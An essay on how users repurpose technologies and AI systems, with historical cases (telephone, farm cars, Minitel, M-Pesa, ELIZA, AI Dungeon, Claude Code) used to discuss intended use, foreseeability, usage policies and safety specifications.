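# How users repurpose AI systems, and what this means for safety rules

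## What intended use, repurposing and misuse mean

Claude Code is a programming assistant that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. Programmers type requests into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, and the assistant writes and runs code for them. People also used it to research holidays, cancel subscriptions and retrieve wedding photos from hard drives, according to a list by the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny that the newsletter writer karozieminski reproduces. Some had never written a line of code, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (2026). Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes the company's surprise at how many non-technical users turned up. Anthropic then built Cowork, a separate product for desk work, for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker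 tasks* (2026).

The intended use of an AI system is the use its developer planned and stated. Repurposing is using the system for a purpose its developer did not plan, whether or not the user alters the system. Neither definition depends on whether the use causes harm or breaks rules.

The meaning of "misuse" is less settled. Some people mean a use that breaks the rules, and others mean a use that hurts somebody. European Union law uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for a use outside the intended purpose that one could expect the provider to anticipate, so a harmless use can count as misuse. The provider is the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

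These terms matter because developers and regulators decide what to test and what to forbid based on how they expect people to use a system. A company that has tested a coding assistant only on coding problems knows little about how well it files a tax return.

### The user the designer had in mind

In her chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), the sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues that designers imagine users with particular tastes, skills and motives, and build that vision into the object. She calls the result a script. For example, an Angolan hoe has two handles because its makers had in mind a woman with a child on her back. But it may turn out that no one takes the role the designers imagined, or that users invent roles of their own.

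Akrich's main case is a solar lighting kit for poorer countries, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp. It began with a government agency that wanted to promote new energy sources and help French makers of solar cells find a market. The designers wanted the kit to work under all circumstances, so they kept the wires short to protect its performance. To stop people from tampering, they chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries, and left out a separate wall switch. In Africa, Akrich found that people could not easily fit the kit to rooms of different sizes, could not buy new tubes or batteries outside the capital, and often could not reach the only switch, which was on the lamp. The contractor who installed the kit also forbade them to call a local electrician, who would know alternating current but might connect this direct-current equipment the wrong way round. Instead, the contractor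 would visit twice a year.

Each of these decisions made sense to the people who made it, but together they allowed only for a user who touched nothing. Akrich admits that she had not thought the plugs and batteries important before she left Paris, and saw their effect only when she watched real users struggle with them. Her fieldwork shows how careful designers can overlook the user entirely, though it covers too few devices to establish how often scripts fail.

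Some objects let users decide more about how to use them. Youth groups in rural Senegal had small generators, which they used themselves, lent to members or rented out to other villagers. The generator stood on a trailer, so people could move it, and they could easily work out what each borrower owed by checking the fuel tank. Custom still limited how people used it. Teachers in one village needed light for evening classes but did not consider renting the generator.

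Akrich starts from a finished design and follows it to its users. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, look at an earlier stage, when people still disagree about what the object is. Their term for this, interpretive flexibility, means both that groups can understand the same artefact differently and that there is more than one way to design it. Around 1890, some cycle engineers saw the air-filled tyre as a solution to vibration. Others valued it for speed, and others still thought it was ugly and likely to make bicycles slip on muddy roads.

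The high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, divided people more sharply. Athletic young men saw it as a fast machine. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel was the only way to go faster at the same pedalling rate. This led to designs such as the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, which had a 56-inch front wheel. Women and elderly men considered the high-wheeler dangerous because hitting a brick or a large stone usually threw an unprepared rider over the handlebar. Designers who also worried about such falls lowered the front wheel and moved the saddle back.

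Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that this approach treats all the groups as equals with a place in the design process, when some groups never get a say. The lighting kit supports their objection, since the designers and industrialists negotiated with their clients, while the villagers encountered only the finished product.

### Three names for a new use

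Scholars who study what people do with a technology once they have it usually call this appropriation. *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies* (Dourish, 2003) defines it as the way people adopt and adapt technologies and work them into what they already do. This covers an office worker who reconfigures a program to suit local needs, and one who uses an unmodified program "to serve new ends". The definition is broad, and much of the customisation it includes does not change what a tool is for.

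*Repurposive Appropriation and Creative Technology Use in Human–Computer Interaction* (Salovaara, 2012) defines repurposive appropriation as a user or group discovering a purpose for a technology that they did not know before. This excludes getting better at a familiar task or copying a new use from a friend. Salovaara divides the discoveries into workarounds, such as photographing a document when no scanner is available, and wholly new activities, such as "scratching" records on a turntable to make music.

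He also deliberately leaves intended use out of the definition. He points out that designers and managers may want different things from the same system, and that advertising, manuals, colleagues and the limits of what the engineers could build distort those intentions before they reach the user. Because users may have no idea what the designer meant, he measures novelty against what the user knew.

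This makes sense for a psychologist of tool use, but a safety team needs the comparison he drops. Someone who reads Cherny's list and then plans a holiday with Claude Code has discovered nothing in Salovaara's sense, because she got the idea from somebody else, but Anthropic still has to deal with a use it did not plan. A programmer who happens to find a function that Anthropic built deliberately has made a discovery, but the company has nothing new to worry about. For safety rules, repurposing therefore has to mean a departure from the developer's plan, even though "plan" is vague.

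The remaining term is innovation in function, which Faulkner and Runde introduced for cases where users put an existing device to another use without significantly altering it. *From dishwashing to dishwasher cooking* (Cardinale and Runde, 2021) illustrates it with Lisa Casali, an Italian food blogger who published a book of dishwasher recipes in 2011. Casali cooks in an ordinary dishwasher. Most people would still call it that because washing dishes is its "proper function", the use that people generally accept and think of first, but for Casali it is both a washer and a cooker. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where the idea was developed, a technology's social identity depends partly on its use and on the place a community gives it.

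Using a coding assistant to plan a holiday is an innovation in function too. The user types a different request without changing the system. Repurposing also includes changing the system itself, for instance by downloading a model and training it further.

### Intended, foreseen, permitted, harmful

People arguing about unplanned use often confuse four questions: whether the developer intended the use, whether anyone foresaw it, whether the rules permit it, and whether it does harm. Answering one does little to settle the others, as five cases show.

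| Use | Intended? | Foreseen? | Permitted? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday with a coding assistant | No | Not on the scale that occurred | Yes | No |
| Cooking a salmon in a dishwasher | No | Yes, by 1970 | Yes | No |
| Riding a high-wheeler at speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Painting graffiti on a building | No | Yes | Usually not | Disputed |
| Writing fraudulent emails with a chatbot | No | Yes | No | Yes |

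Cooking salmon in a dishwasher is a harmless unplanned use that the industry knew about early on. Cardinale and Runde mention a 1970 photograph of an appliance company executive displaying a whole foil-wrapped fish just out of a dishwasher. The high-wheeler, by contrast, was dangerous even when used as its makers intended. Everyone knew that riders could go over the handlebar, but a safety review that covered only departures from intended use would have missed this danger.

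Graffiti is harder to classify. *Inventing New Uses for Tools* (Salovaara, 2008) takes the example from Ron Eglash, who studies who has the power to decide what a technology is for. The architect and the graffiti artist interpret the same wall differently, so they disagree about whether the paint is damage.

The questions are partly connected. Anyone who intends a use has foreseen it. And nobody can write a specific ban on a use that nobody has thought of, so most unforeseen uses are permitted by default. The exception is a blanket ban, such as the lighting contractor's rule against all local repairs. Blanket bans cover unforeseen uses, but they also block useful ones. The kit's owners weren't allowed to fix a lamp that failed between his visits. Similarly, a coding assistant that refused everything except code would avoid making mistakes on tax returns, but it also couldn't help people find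 their wedding photos.

The table leaves out the most worrying combination, a use that the developer did not intend or foresee, that the rules therefore allow, and that hurts people. It has to, because anyone who can list such a use in advance has foreseen it. This is why lawyers often prefer "foreseeable", which covers what a careful provider should have anticipated, to "foreseen", which covers only what somebody did anticipate.

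### Who decides what a thing is for

Designers are rarely the only people who decide what a product is for. In the case of the lighting kit, there were at least three honest answers. The designers wanted equipment that would not break. Their clients were the agency that donated the kits and the government that received them, and neither would use the lamps. The people who did use them wanted a light they could switch off.

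Sellers also describe what a product is for, and they have reason to describe it broadly, because every extra use is another reason to buy. Designers have reason to keep the list of uses short, because they have to make the product work reliably. In workplaces, the buyer is usually a manager. Some organisational researchers call a use "faithful" when it conforms to the "spirit" of the technology, meaning its intended use, but Salovaara's 2012 review cites several long-term studies in which unfaithful uses improved how people worked.

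Regulators need an intended purpose definite enough to hold somebody to. They also deal with cases where a wrong guess about use injures people. Salovaara, who is sympathetic to inventive users, concedes in his 2008 paper that occupational health and safety-critical systems may call for a single interpretation, because a new use could harm the user or other people. Even so, some people will use products in ways the designer didn't intend and the regulator didn't approve, such as cooking fish in a dishwasher.

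### Systems with no single intended use

All of this is manageable when a product has one main purpose, but a general-purpose AI system has many. Nobody has to rebuild it for each one, and a user can switch between them by writing a new sentence. The developer trains the system to respond to nearly every kind of request and cannot list the requests beforehand. The developer can say little more about the system's purpose than that it helps people with what they ask, which excludes almost nothing.

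Cardinale and Runde cite research suggesting that the use of ordinary software drifts from its designers' intentions more readily than the use of physical devices does. This also happens with general-purpose AI, even in products that have a stated audience. When Anthropic sorted 1.2 million sessions of Cowork from May 2026 into 20 categories of work, the largest category accounted for only a third of them.

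A model that its developer built for no particular purpose may gain a narrow one when somebody builds a service on it. Anthropic made Claude Code for programming, and a bank can put a general-purpose model behind its help desk to answer account queries. EU law calls the bank a deployer, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority. Customers may well ask the help desk for something else, such as a recipe, and the bank's purpose limits them only as far as the bank can enforce it.

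Developers write two kinds of document to govern these uses. A safety specification describes how the system should and should not behave, and the developer trains and tests the system against it. A usage policy is the developer's published rules on what users may do with the system. The usage policy forbids a user to ask for the fraudulent email, and a user who asks anyway may lose the account. Under the specification, the system should refuse the request, and if it writes the email, the developer has a fault to fix. The lighting kit had a rough version of each. Its non-standard plug made tampering difficult, as a specification is meant to make misuse difficult, while the contractor's ban on electricians, like a usage policy, relied on people to obey.

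A usage policy covers only one of the four questions, whether a use is permitted. A specification has to cover more, because the system must respond somehow to every request, including those no one at the company imagined. A policy that only lists forbidden uses allows people to plan a holiday with a coding assistant, whether or not anybody has checked how well the assistant reads a ferry timetable.

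## How users found new uses for earlier technologies

Companies were dealing with unplanned uses of their products long before chatbots had usage policies. American telephone companies sold the telephone as a business tool, but customers used it to chat. Farmers used their cars to power saws and washing machines. The French used Minitel, a state information service, to flirt. Kenyans in a trial of M-Pesa, which was meant for repaying loans by mobile phone, used it to send one another money. Historians and participants have recorded what each maker assumed, how it learned that it was wrong, how it responded, and what happened to the risks and rules.

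### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell introduced his telephone in 1876, and by 1900 Americans had more than a million of them. Telephone companies advertised mainly to businesses. Doctors and drugstores bought telephones to handle orders, and businessmen kept one at home so that people could reach them quickly, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) attributes this focus on business to the industry's promoters, who saw the telephone as the telegraph's direct descendant and expected people to use it in the same way.

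People used the telephone to chat, though the companies had not meant to sell it for that. In 1909 one telephone company manager surveyed how customers used the service and classed 30% of all calls as "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. He disapproved of these calls, and Smithsonian magazine doesn't explain how he told gossip from business. A call to a neighbour about the price of eggs that turned to a wedding could have been counted as either. But even if the true share was half his figure, about one call in seven was social.

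At first the telephone companies tried to discourage social calls. They printed notices in their directories explaining that a proper call was functional and quick, as Fischer told an interviewer for WNYC Studios. They also had a financial reason, because where subscribers paid a flat rate, a long chat tied up the line and earned nothing. Two companies, in Indiana and Oregon, asked their state regulators to let them charge extra for each call because women were gossiping at such length. Subscribers crowded into the Indiana hearing to say they didn't mind, and the commission ruled that it could do nothing. Oregon's commission denounced gossip but ruled much the same way.

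According to Fischer, AT&T, the dominant company, changed its mind about social calls in the 1920s. Managers from fields such as marketing and journalism succeeded older ones from the telegraph business. The company had also noticed that the car, which people then bought largely for pleasure, was spreading much faster than the telephone. One of the new executives told a private conference that the company had been wrong to suppress social calls. He compared this to carmakers telling their customers not to drive on Sundays.

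Some local telephone companies encouraged social calls sooner than the rest of the industry. In 1911, one in California was advertising the telephone as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives. The industry as a whole had known for years that customers used the telephone to chat before it decided to encourage them. AT&T changed course when people with a different idea of the business took over, and better information doesn't seem to have been the reason.

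The telephone companies had more success in teaching people how to behave on a call. *Disciplining Telephone Users*, a paper on the years from 1880 to 1920, argues that advertising, printed instructions and corrections from operators largely worked. By the 1920s Americans answered promptly and followed set forms of speech. The paper contrasts this with the work of scholars who treat rule-breaking callers as evidence of users' power. The two accounts are compatible, because the companies taught people what to say on the phone but could not control whom they called or why.

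On rural party lines, where several households shared a wire, telephone companies gave up trying to stop neighbours from chatting and eavesdropping. *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity* (Kline, 2002) reports that AT&T instead designed a farm telephone that would work with so many people on the line. Other problems had no such technical fix. Strangers as well as friends could now call people at home, and Smithsonian magazine notes that swindlers were fond of the telephone.

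### The car as a farm engine

Carmakers sold cars as transport, but from as early as 1903 farm families also saw them as engines that could drive other machines. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, collected the evidence from farm journals, company archives and interviews. In 1903 a Kansas farmer explained in the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm paper, how to raise the back axle on blocks and loop a belt round one wheel to drive a corn sheller, grinder, saw or pump.

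Some rural owners used their cars to bale hay, press cider and, less often, churn butter or wash clothes. One rancher sheared his sheep with a Cadillac. In 1915 a Maine farmer used his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery. Of 23 New York farm families interviewed in the 1990s, seven remembered that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, a pickup truck or a source of power. Pinch had earlier studied interpretive flexibility, the way different groups understand the same technology differently, in bicycles whose design was still in dispute. With the car, this flexibility returned after the basic design had settled.

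Carmakers learned from farm journals and letters that farmers were using car engines to run other machinery. In 1906 the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven makers about the practice, and six were firmly against it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds on corners. If a farmer jacked up only one driven wheel, that wheel spun while the other stood still for the whole job, which strained the gears. The seventh maker, REO, also disapproved, but conceded that farmers could save a good deal of labour if they harnessed the engine properly. For the next decade the journal advised its readers to buy a separate stationary engine, although several farmers wrote in to say that the car had served them well.

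The makers worried mainly about the machine, but people standing nearby also had reason to worry. In 1910 a suburban humorist described his car falling off its jack and racing across the back yard, dragging the washing machine and the servant with it. Kline and Pinch give no accident figures, so it is unclear how often such accidents really happened.

Ford was much friendlier to the practice. In 1903, Henry Ford posed for a photograph sawing wood with one of his cars. After the Model T came out in late 1908, the company's magazines and sales bulletins printed many stories about farmers who had put it to work, which suited the company's slogan, "the universal car".

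In 1912 other firms began to sell kits for taking power from a parked car, which farmers had been doing with improvised equipment. The kits became common in 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce. The better ones dealt with the carmakers' objection. Some raised both back wheels and took power from the axle, while a $35 kit from Minnesota left the wheels on the ground and took power from the crankshaft at the front. In 1919 the *Rural New Yorker* started to recommend such kits.

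More elaborate kits, at $97.50 to $350, turned the car into a tractor. They typically included tractor-like drive wheels, a heavy axle, a large radiator and gears that cut the speed to about three miles an hour. Kline and Pinch counted 22 companies that made them. Most of the kits were not sold for long, although the Pullford Company of Illinois was still advertising its kit in 1940.

Ford stopped tolerating conversions once it had its own trucks and tractors to sell. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealership if they converted its cars into trucks and other "makeshifts". The next year it brought out a one-ton truck and told dealers not to sell truck kits. Kit sales still rose, and in 1918 the company warned owners that altering their cars in this way would void the warranty. The tractor makers' trade association asked the War Industries Board, which was rationing iron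 and steel, to ban the manufacture of tractor kits. Kline and Pinch could not establish whether the board agreed.

Better machines did more to end the practice than any of these threats. The first petrol tractors were nearly as heavy and expensive as the steam engines they were modelled on, and the tractor trade almost collapsed in 1912. Manufacturers then designed smaller, cheaper tractors that could also drive other machinery by belt. For laundry, Maytag had a washing machine with its own petrol engine in 1915. The change was slow because many farmers could not afford the new equipment. During the farm crisis of the 1920s and 1930s, families kept using the cars they had bought in better times. Cheap government loans in the 1930s helped many more farmers buy tractors. Richer farmers had switched earlier. A 1929 survey of 538 well-off Minnesota farms found tractors on nearly half and did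 not mention anyone running a belt from a car.

### Minitel

In 1978 two French civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, urged their president to join computers to the telephone network as a national project. The state telephone administration built a system called Teletel and gave away millions of terminals, called Minitels. Anyone with a telephone line could have one. The planners expected households to use it to look things up, starting with an electronic telephone directory. According to Feenberg's *From Information to Communication*, early official documents hardly mention messages between people.

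Residents in a trial at Vélizy, near Paris, were given a message channel for sending comments to the project team, and they turned it into a forum for talking to one another. In 1982 hackers did something similar with the technical support facility of an information service called Grétel. Its operators resisted feebly, though Feenberg suspects they were only pretending. They then adopted the invention and grew rich from it. Dozens of services imitated it, and the "pink" ones, where people under false names looked for romantic or sexual conversation, became the best-known thing about Minitel.

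In the first six months of 1986, users made 122 million calls and spent 13 million hours on the whole system, according to Time. In 1987 the pink services alone took almost 2 million hours a month, nearly half of all consumer traffic, according to the OECD's *L'expérience française du Minitel* (1998). Feenberg puts messaging of every kind at 40% of domestic hours in the same year. The two sources evidently define their categories differently, but both show usage far from what the planners intended.

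Hours of use do not measure how many people used a service, however. Feenberg notes that only a minority of users took part in messaging, and in 1988 some 85% of users had consulted the directory in the previous month. The planners correctly predicted what most people would do with a Minitel, but did not foresee that the heaviest users would spend whole evenings on messaging.

The administration must have noticed these uses, because it billed customers for their time online. Under a system called Kiosk, it added the charges to their telephone bills, paid the companies that ran the services and kept a share. At first, only established publishers could join. Newcomers got round this by printing fake newspapers, and the administration usually connected them anyway and took a third of their revenue, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*. In 1986 the state stopped requiring a publisher's licence.

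The new use made the system less reliable for everyone else. In the summer of 1985, hundreds of thousands of people switching between messaging services overloaded Transpac, the data network that carried them. The network crashed, cutting off banks and government agencies. The services also cheated some of their customers. Because customers paid for the time they spent connected, operators hired staff, often young men posing as women, to keep them talking, and later used software to solicit them. Telephone bills gave a single total without listing the services visited, so employees could chat at their employer's expense.

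By 1987 newspapers and opposition politicians were attacking the pink services, and companies were blocking the main consumer access code, 3615, on their office lines. Average monthly use of that code fell from 70.6 minutes in January to 52 in November. The government and the telephone company responded with what people called the "moralisation" of Minitel, which did not include a ban on the chat rooms. They wrote a code of ethics, set up a committee to settle disputes over access codes, introduced separate price tiers for consumer and professional services, and advertised Minitel as a business tool.

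Business traffic grew quickly. Messaging's share of consumer time, excluding the directory, fell from 34.6% in 1988 to 26.9% in 1992, but its estimated hours rose from about 14 million to about 17 million. These estimates are based on the OECD's figures for the directory's hours and its share of all use. In 1988, for example, the directory took 13.2 million hours, or 18% of the total, and messaging took 19%. At the 1987 rate, the pink services alone would have taken nearly 24 million hours in a year. The categories may not match exactly, but it looks as though the scandal drove away many chatters in its first year and messaging then recovered part of the loss.

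### M-Pesa

M-Pesa began as a plan by Vodafone and Safaricom, the Kenyan mobile operator in its group, to let borrowers repay loans by text message. Customers of Faulu Kenya, a lender to small businesses, had been meeting weekly in groups of about 20 to give their repayments in cash to a treasurer. The treasurer then carried the money to a bank, sometimes on a long bus journey, with other members as bodyguards. A British government fund provided nearly £1 million for the project, which Vodafone had to match. Hughes, who started the project at Vodafone, and Lonie, who ran it in Kenya, describe what followed in *M-PESA* (2007).

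The pilot opened on 11 October 2005 with eight shops and nearly 500 borrowers, each of whom received a free phone and a few dollars of credit. They could deposit and withdraw cash at the shops, repay their loans and send money to another person. Money transfer was part of the original design rather than something Kenyan users invented, although the designers had built the service around loan repayment.

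Lonie's team watched the transactions and tried to guess what users were doing, then sent researchers to ask them. Cracknell (2015), in *The Safaricom M-PESA Pilot Test*, adds that the team traced unusual transactions to individual customers and that the consultancy MicroSave held group discussions with users.

Some people used M-Pesa to store cash overnight because the banks closed before the shops did. Travellers deposited cash before a journey and withdrew it on arrival so they didn't have to carry it. Businesses used it to pay each other, and one woman used it to send her husband his bus fare home after he was robbed. Other customers bought airtime and sent it to relatives in the countryside as a gift in place of money.

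Repaying loans by phone, meanwhile, was causing problems for the lender, Faulu. It kept its records by hand, and some borrowers still paid in cash, so it had to maintain two sets of books and reconcile them. People also repaid loans through other members' phones, which gave Faulu more entries to sort out. Attendance at the weekly meetings, which Faulu considered valuable, fell because borrowers no longer needed to bring money. Cracknell also reports that loan repayments alone would not have earned the shops enough to make the business worthwhile.

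Safaricom therefore removed the menu for loan repayments. It launched M-Pesa nationally in March 2007 under the slogan "Send Money Home", and customers could use it only to deposit and withdraw cash, send money to each other, and buy airtime. More than 20,000 people registered in the first month, and the number of registered users rose from 2.075 million in March 2008 to 6.175 million a year later, according to Retail Banker International (2009).

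The move to a national service also forced the company to tighten its security. Shop assistants had shared one phone and one PIN during the pilot, but for the launch each had a separate identity and a secret PIN. Kenya's central bank had met the team during the pilot but took little interest because of the small sums involved. Before the national launch, it wanted demonstrations, documents and a formal legal opinion, although Kenya still had no clear rules for electronic money.

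Customers kept finding uses for M-Pesa. *Mobile Banking* cites a survey in which three out of four users said they saved money with it. An early sign of this was that people in the pilot had used the service to keep money safe overnight. Safaricom and Equity Bank introduced M-Kesho, a linked savings account that paid interest.

### Suppressing, tolerating or building in the new use

Makers had some success in suppressing a use when they controlled something people needed for it, and more when people had a good alternative. Printing a notice in the directory gave telephone companies no control over how people used the phone, and callers had no better way to chat with someone miles away. Ford could discipline its dealers because it had a contract with them, but it had none with the kit makers. The French state set the prices and issued the access codes, and employers could block the chat services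 at work, which together reduced the traffic but did not end it.

Disapproval also made the practice less safe. Carmakers told farmers not to run a belt from a wheel, and they were right that this could damage the differential. But farmers went on doing it, and accessory firms worked out how to do it without wrecking the gears. If a maker expects people to ignore its warning, it can do more good by explaining the least dangerous method. Such advice might read as permission and draw in people who would otherwise have stayed away. This objection is weak for the farm car, since farmers needed the power and were already sharing instructions in the journals. It would be stronger for a use that few people had thought of.

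Tolerating new uses worked as long as the person who chose the use also suffered most of the damage. A farmer who wore out his differential paid for the repair himself. But Minitel's users shared a network, so when the chatters overloaded it, a bank that had no part in the chat lost its connection. Ford and the French administration also profited from the new uses. Ford got free publicity, and the administration got a share of the revenue from each minute online, so it had little reason to check who was really typing. Ford stopped tolerating the new uses once it had competing products to sell, and the French administration did so only after a scandal.

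Makers who built a new use into their product did best when they had found out why people wanted it. Safaricom asked its customers, then removed the parts of the service they could do without. Tractor makers gave farmers a belt drive that did not need a jack. Copying a product's outward features was less reliable. Cracknell recounts that Vodafone and others wrongly assumed they could take the whole Kenyan service to almost any market. In Afghanistan, the service turned out to appeal as a way to pay salaries to people in remote places.

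Building a use into a product also leaves some parties worse off and creates new obligations. Faulu had provided customers and staff for the trial, but the final product no longer included loan repayment. Once Safaricom advertised money transfers to the whole country, it had to satisfy the central bank, which had not been very concerned about a trial with 500 borrowers. A company that adopts a use its users invented has to test and support it as an intended use.

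The companies chose among these responses mostly for commercial reasons. Within about ten years, Ford praised the farm car, forbade its dealers to convert it and sold a replacement, although the dangers of the jack and belt had not changed. A company's attitude to a new use is therefore poor evidence of how safe that use is.

### What four successes can prove

All four products became famous, so they are a biased sample. Britain's Prestel, a videotex service like Minitel, opened three years earlier but had only 76,000 subscribers after five years. Most other public videotex experiments failed too. If Prestel's customers found a clever use for it that never caught on, few historians would have had reason to record it. The same applies to farm inventions that soon broke and to unpopular ways of using the telephone.

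Survivorship bias in these stories undermines one popular lesson drawn from them, that unplanned uses generally turn out well if companies leave people alone. The cases don't show how often new uses succeed or how often they hurt someone. Harmful uses are especially easy to leave out of the record. Telephone fraud and Minitel's paid impostors each get a few lines in these accounts, and nobody counts the victims.

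A fair estimate would need a list of unplanned uses drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The closest example here is Hughes and Lonie's list of seven uses from the M-Pesa pilot. Some, such as sending money to family, grew into the main business. Others, such as repaying a loan for a colleague who had sold the phone, did not develop further. But Hughes and Lonie had built the service, and they were writing after its launch had gone well.

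The researchers' aims matter too. Kline and Pinch set out to show that users help to shape technology, and they looked for farmers who did. The abstract of Fischer's 1990 article credits only consumers with making the telephone a way to socialize. In his later account, Fischer gives AT&T's executives a larger part, citing a change of managers and envy of the car industry.

Other conclusions do not depend on how the cases were picked. One example is enough to prove that a capable company can misjudge what its product is for, and these cases provide four. The makers had not planned the new uses, but they had seen them or made room for them, and failed to grasp how much they would matter. Henry Ford had sawn wood with a car five years before the Model T, the Vélizy residents had shown that they wanted to talk, M-Pesa had a transfer function on its first menu, and a telephone manager had timed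 customers' gossip. These details count against the usual picture of a maker taken by surprise. The cases are therefore good evidence for watching what customers do, but they offer little guidance on uses that nobody has imagined.

Speed is another reason for caution in applying these cases to AI. By Fischer's account, the telephone industry took about half a century to embrace chatting. Minitel went from the Grétel hack to moralisation in five years, and M-Pesa went from pilot to national launch in 17 months. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, but software should be quicker because it is easier to repurpose. A farmer who wanted to saw wood with a car needed a jack, a belt and some mechanical skill. Someone who wants a new use from a general-purpose AI system only has to type a different request, and can share the wording with thousands of others the same afternoon, so a maker that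 took ten years to change its mind would be far too late.

AI developers can also act faster than Ford or AT&T could. AT&T had to design a new telephone for party lines and get it to the farms. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the model's responses for all users at once. But once people have downloaded a model to their own machines, the developer has no more control over those copies than Ford had over cars it had already sold to farmers.

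## How people have repurposed AI systems

A large language model learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it, and its developer then trains it to follow instructions. A single model can draft a letter, explain a tax form and write a program because it learned from examples of all three. To try a new use, a user only has to ask in ordinary language, and a failed attempt usually takes about a minute.

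Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school in Pennsylvania, showed ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to undergraduates in its first months. Perhaps a tenth of them had tried it in the previous week, he recalls in One Useful Thing's *The street finds its own uses for things, AI Edition*. Within a couple of weeks, they had told him of dozens of uses he never expected. Some had it explain difficult concepts as if to a ten-year-old, and one who had never asked for a letter of recommendation had it draft the request. These uses surprised Mollick, but they were not much of a departure from OpenAI's plan, because it had built ChatGPT to answer questions on almost any subject.

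An AI system built for one task is harder to repurpose than a general-purpose one. A program that rates offenders from one to ten will produce a number from one to ten whatever anyone types. People repurpose it afterwards, by using the number in a decision it was not made for. That usually takes an institution, because somebody needs the authority to make the decision and somebody else has to give them the number. The person the decision is about may have no say in any of this.

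### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to study how people and computers might converse in ordinary language. According to his 1966 paper *ELIZA*, the program searched a typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If a user typed that the program seemed to hate her, one rule picked out the words between "you" and "me" and put them into a question about what made her think it hated her. When the program found no keyword, it used a stock remark or returned to something she had mentioned earlier.

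The rules came from a script, which a programmer could swap for another. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

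Joseph Weizenbaum meant his program ELIZA as a demonstration, but people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalls that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet soon after she began talking to it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's sessions, they accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. In 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues, who were working on a similar program, proposed that hospitals short of therapists could one day use such a system to treat several hundred patients an hour. The idea appalled Weizenbaum, and he became a prominent critic of giving computers work that calls for human understanding.

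The users who chose to confide in ELIZA bore the risk themselves, which was mainly to their privacy, since Weizenbaum controlled the machine. He could have foreseen part of this, because he had written a therapist's script and his 1966 paper noted that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. But a notice that ELIZA was only a program would not have stopped his secretary, who knew that already. Weizenbaum published these anecdotes ten years later to support an argument, and nobody counted how many users confided in the program. Still, they show that people will tell their troubles to a machine they know to be simple, as many have since done with ChatGPT.

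Under Colby's proposal, by contrast, hospitals would have chosen the program for their patients, some of whom might have had no other treatment available.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that Nick Walton released in 2019 and developed through his company, Latitude. Unlike older text adventures, which recognised a limited set of commands, it lets the player type any action, and a language model writes what happens next. In 2020 Latitude gave paying players a version that ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model.

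Many players used the game to write sexual fiction. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reported that OpenAI found some were producing sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act. In April 2021 Latitude introduced a filter and let its staff review private stories it flagged. The filter also stopped innocent players, including some who had mentioned an eight-year-old laptop. Players were angry about the errors and about strangers reading stories they had thought were private, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Latitude later stopped having staff review unpublished stories, kept limits on what the game would generate, and switched to models from other suppliers.

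It is hard to say exactly where repurposing began here, because Latitude had promised a game in which players could do anything. That promise arguably covered a romance between two adult characters, but it did not cover sexual stories about children. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also had its own view of what the model was for. When a company builds a product on another company's model, a use can fit the product's purpose and still break the supplier's rules.

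The players chose the new use. An adult who wrote private fiction about other adults put hardly anyone else at risk, but the stories about children raised wider concerns, and some countries outlaw such material even in writing. The response also harmed players who had done nothing wrong. Latitude and OpenAI could have predicted sexual use, because people had flirted on Minitel as soon as they could exchange messages, and AI Dungeon's players had been writing sexual stories before GPT-3 arrived. It was harder to predict how badly a crude filter would misfire, though a small trial might have shown that it would flag an innocent mention of a laptop.

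### From Claude Code to Cowork

Claude Code could do more than programming from the start. Its creator, Boris Cherny, gives its history in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic. Cherny had joined the company in September 2024 and wanted to learn how its models worked with other software, so he built a small tool in the terminal, where he didn't have to design an interface. When he asked it what music he was listening to, the model wrote a short program, in a language he did not know, to query his music player. This surprised him because, as an engineer, he would not have thought to answer the question with code.

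In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, the programmer Willison (2026) explains that Claude Code proved so versatile because it can help with anything a person could do by running code or typing commands, which covers nearly everything a computer does. Willison had long called it a general agent "disguised as a developer tool". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering.

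VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* quotes Cherny's list of unexpected uses, which also includes cleaning up email, building slide decks, monitoring plants and controlling an oven. In late 2025, Lenny's Newsletter collected similar examples from readers. One reader, Justin Dielmann, had Claude Code find his duplicate files, sort his downloads and suggest which old files he could delete.

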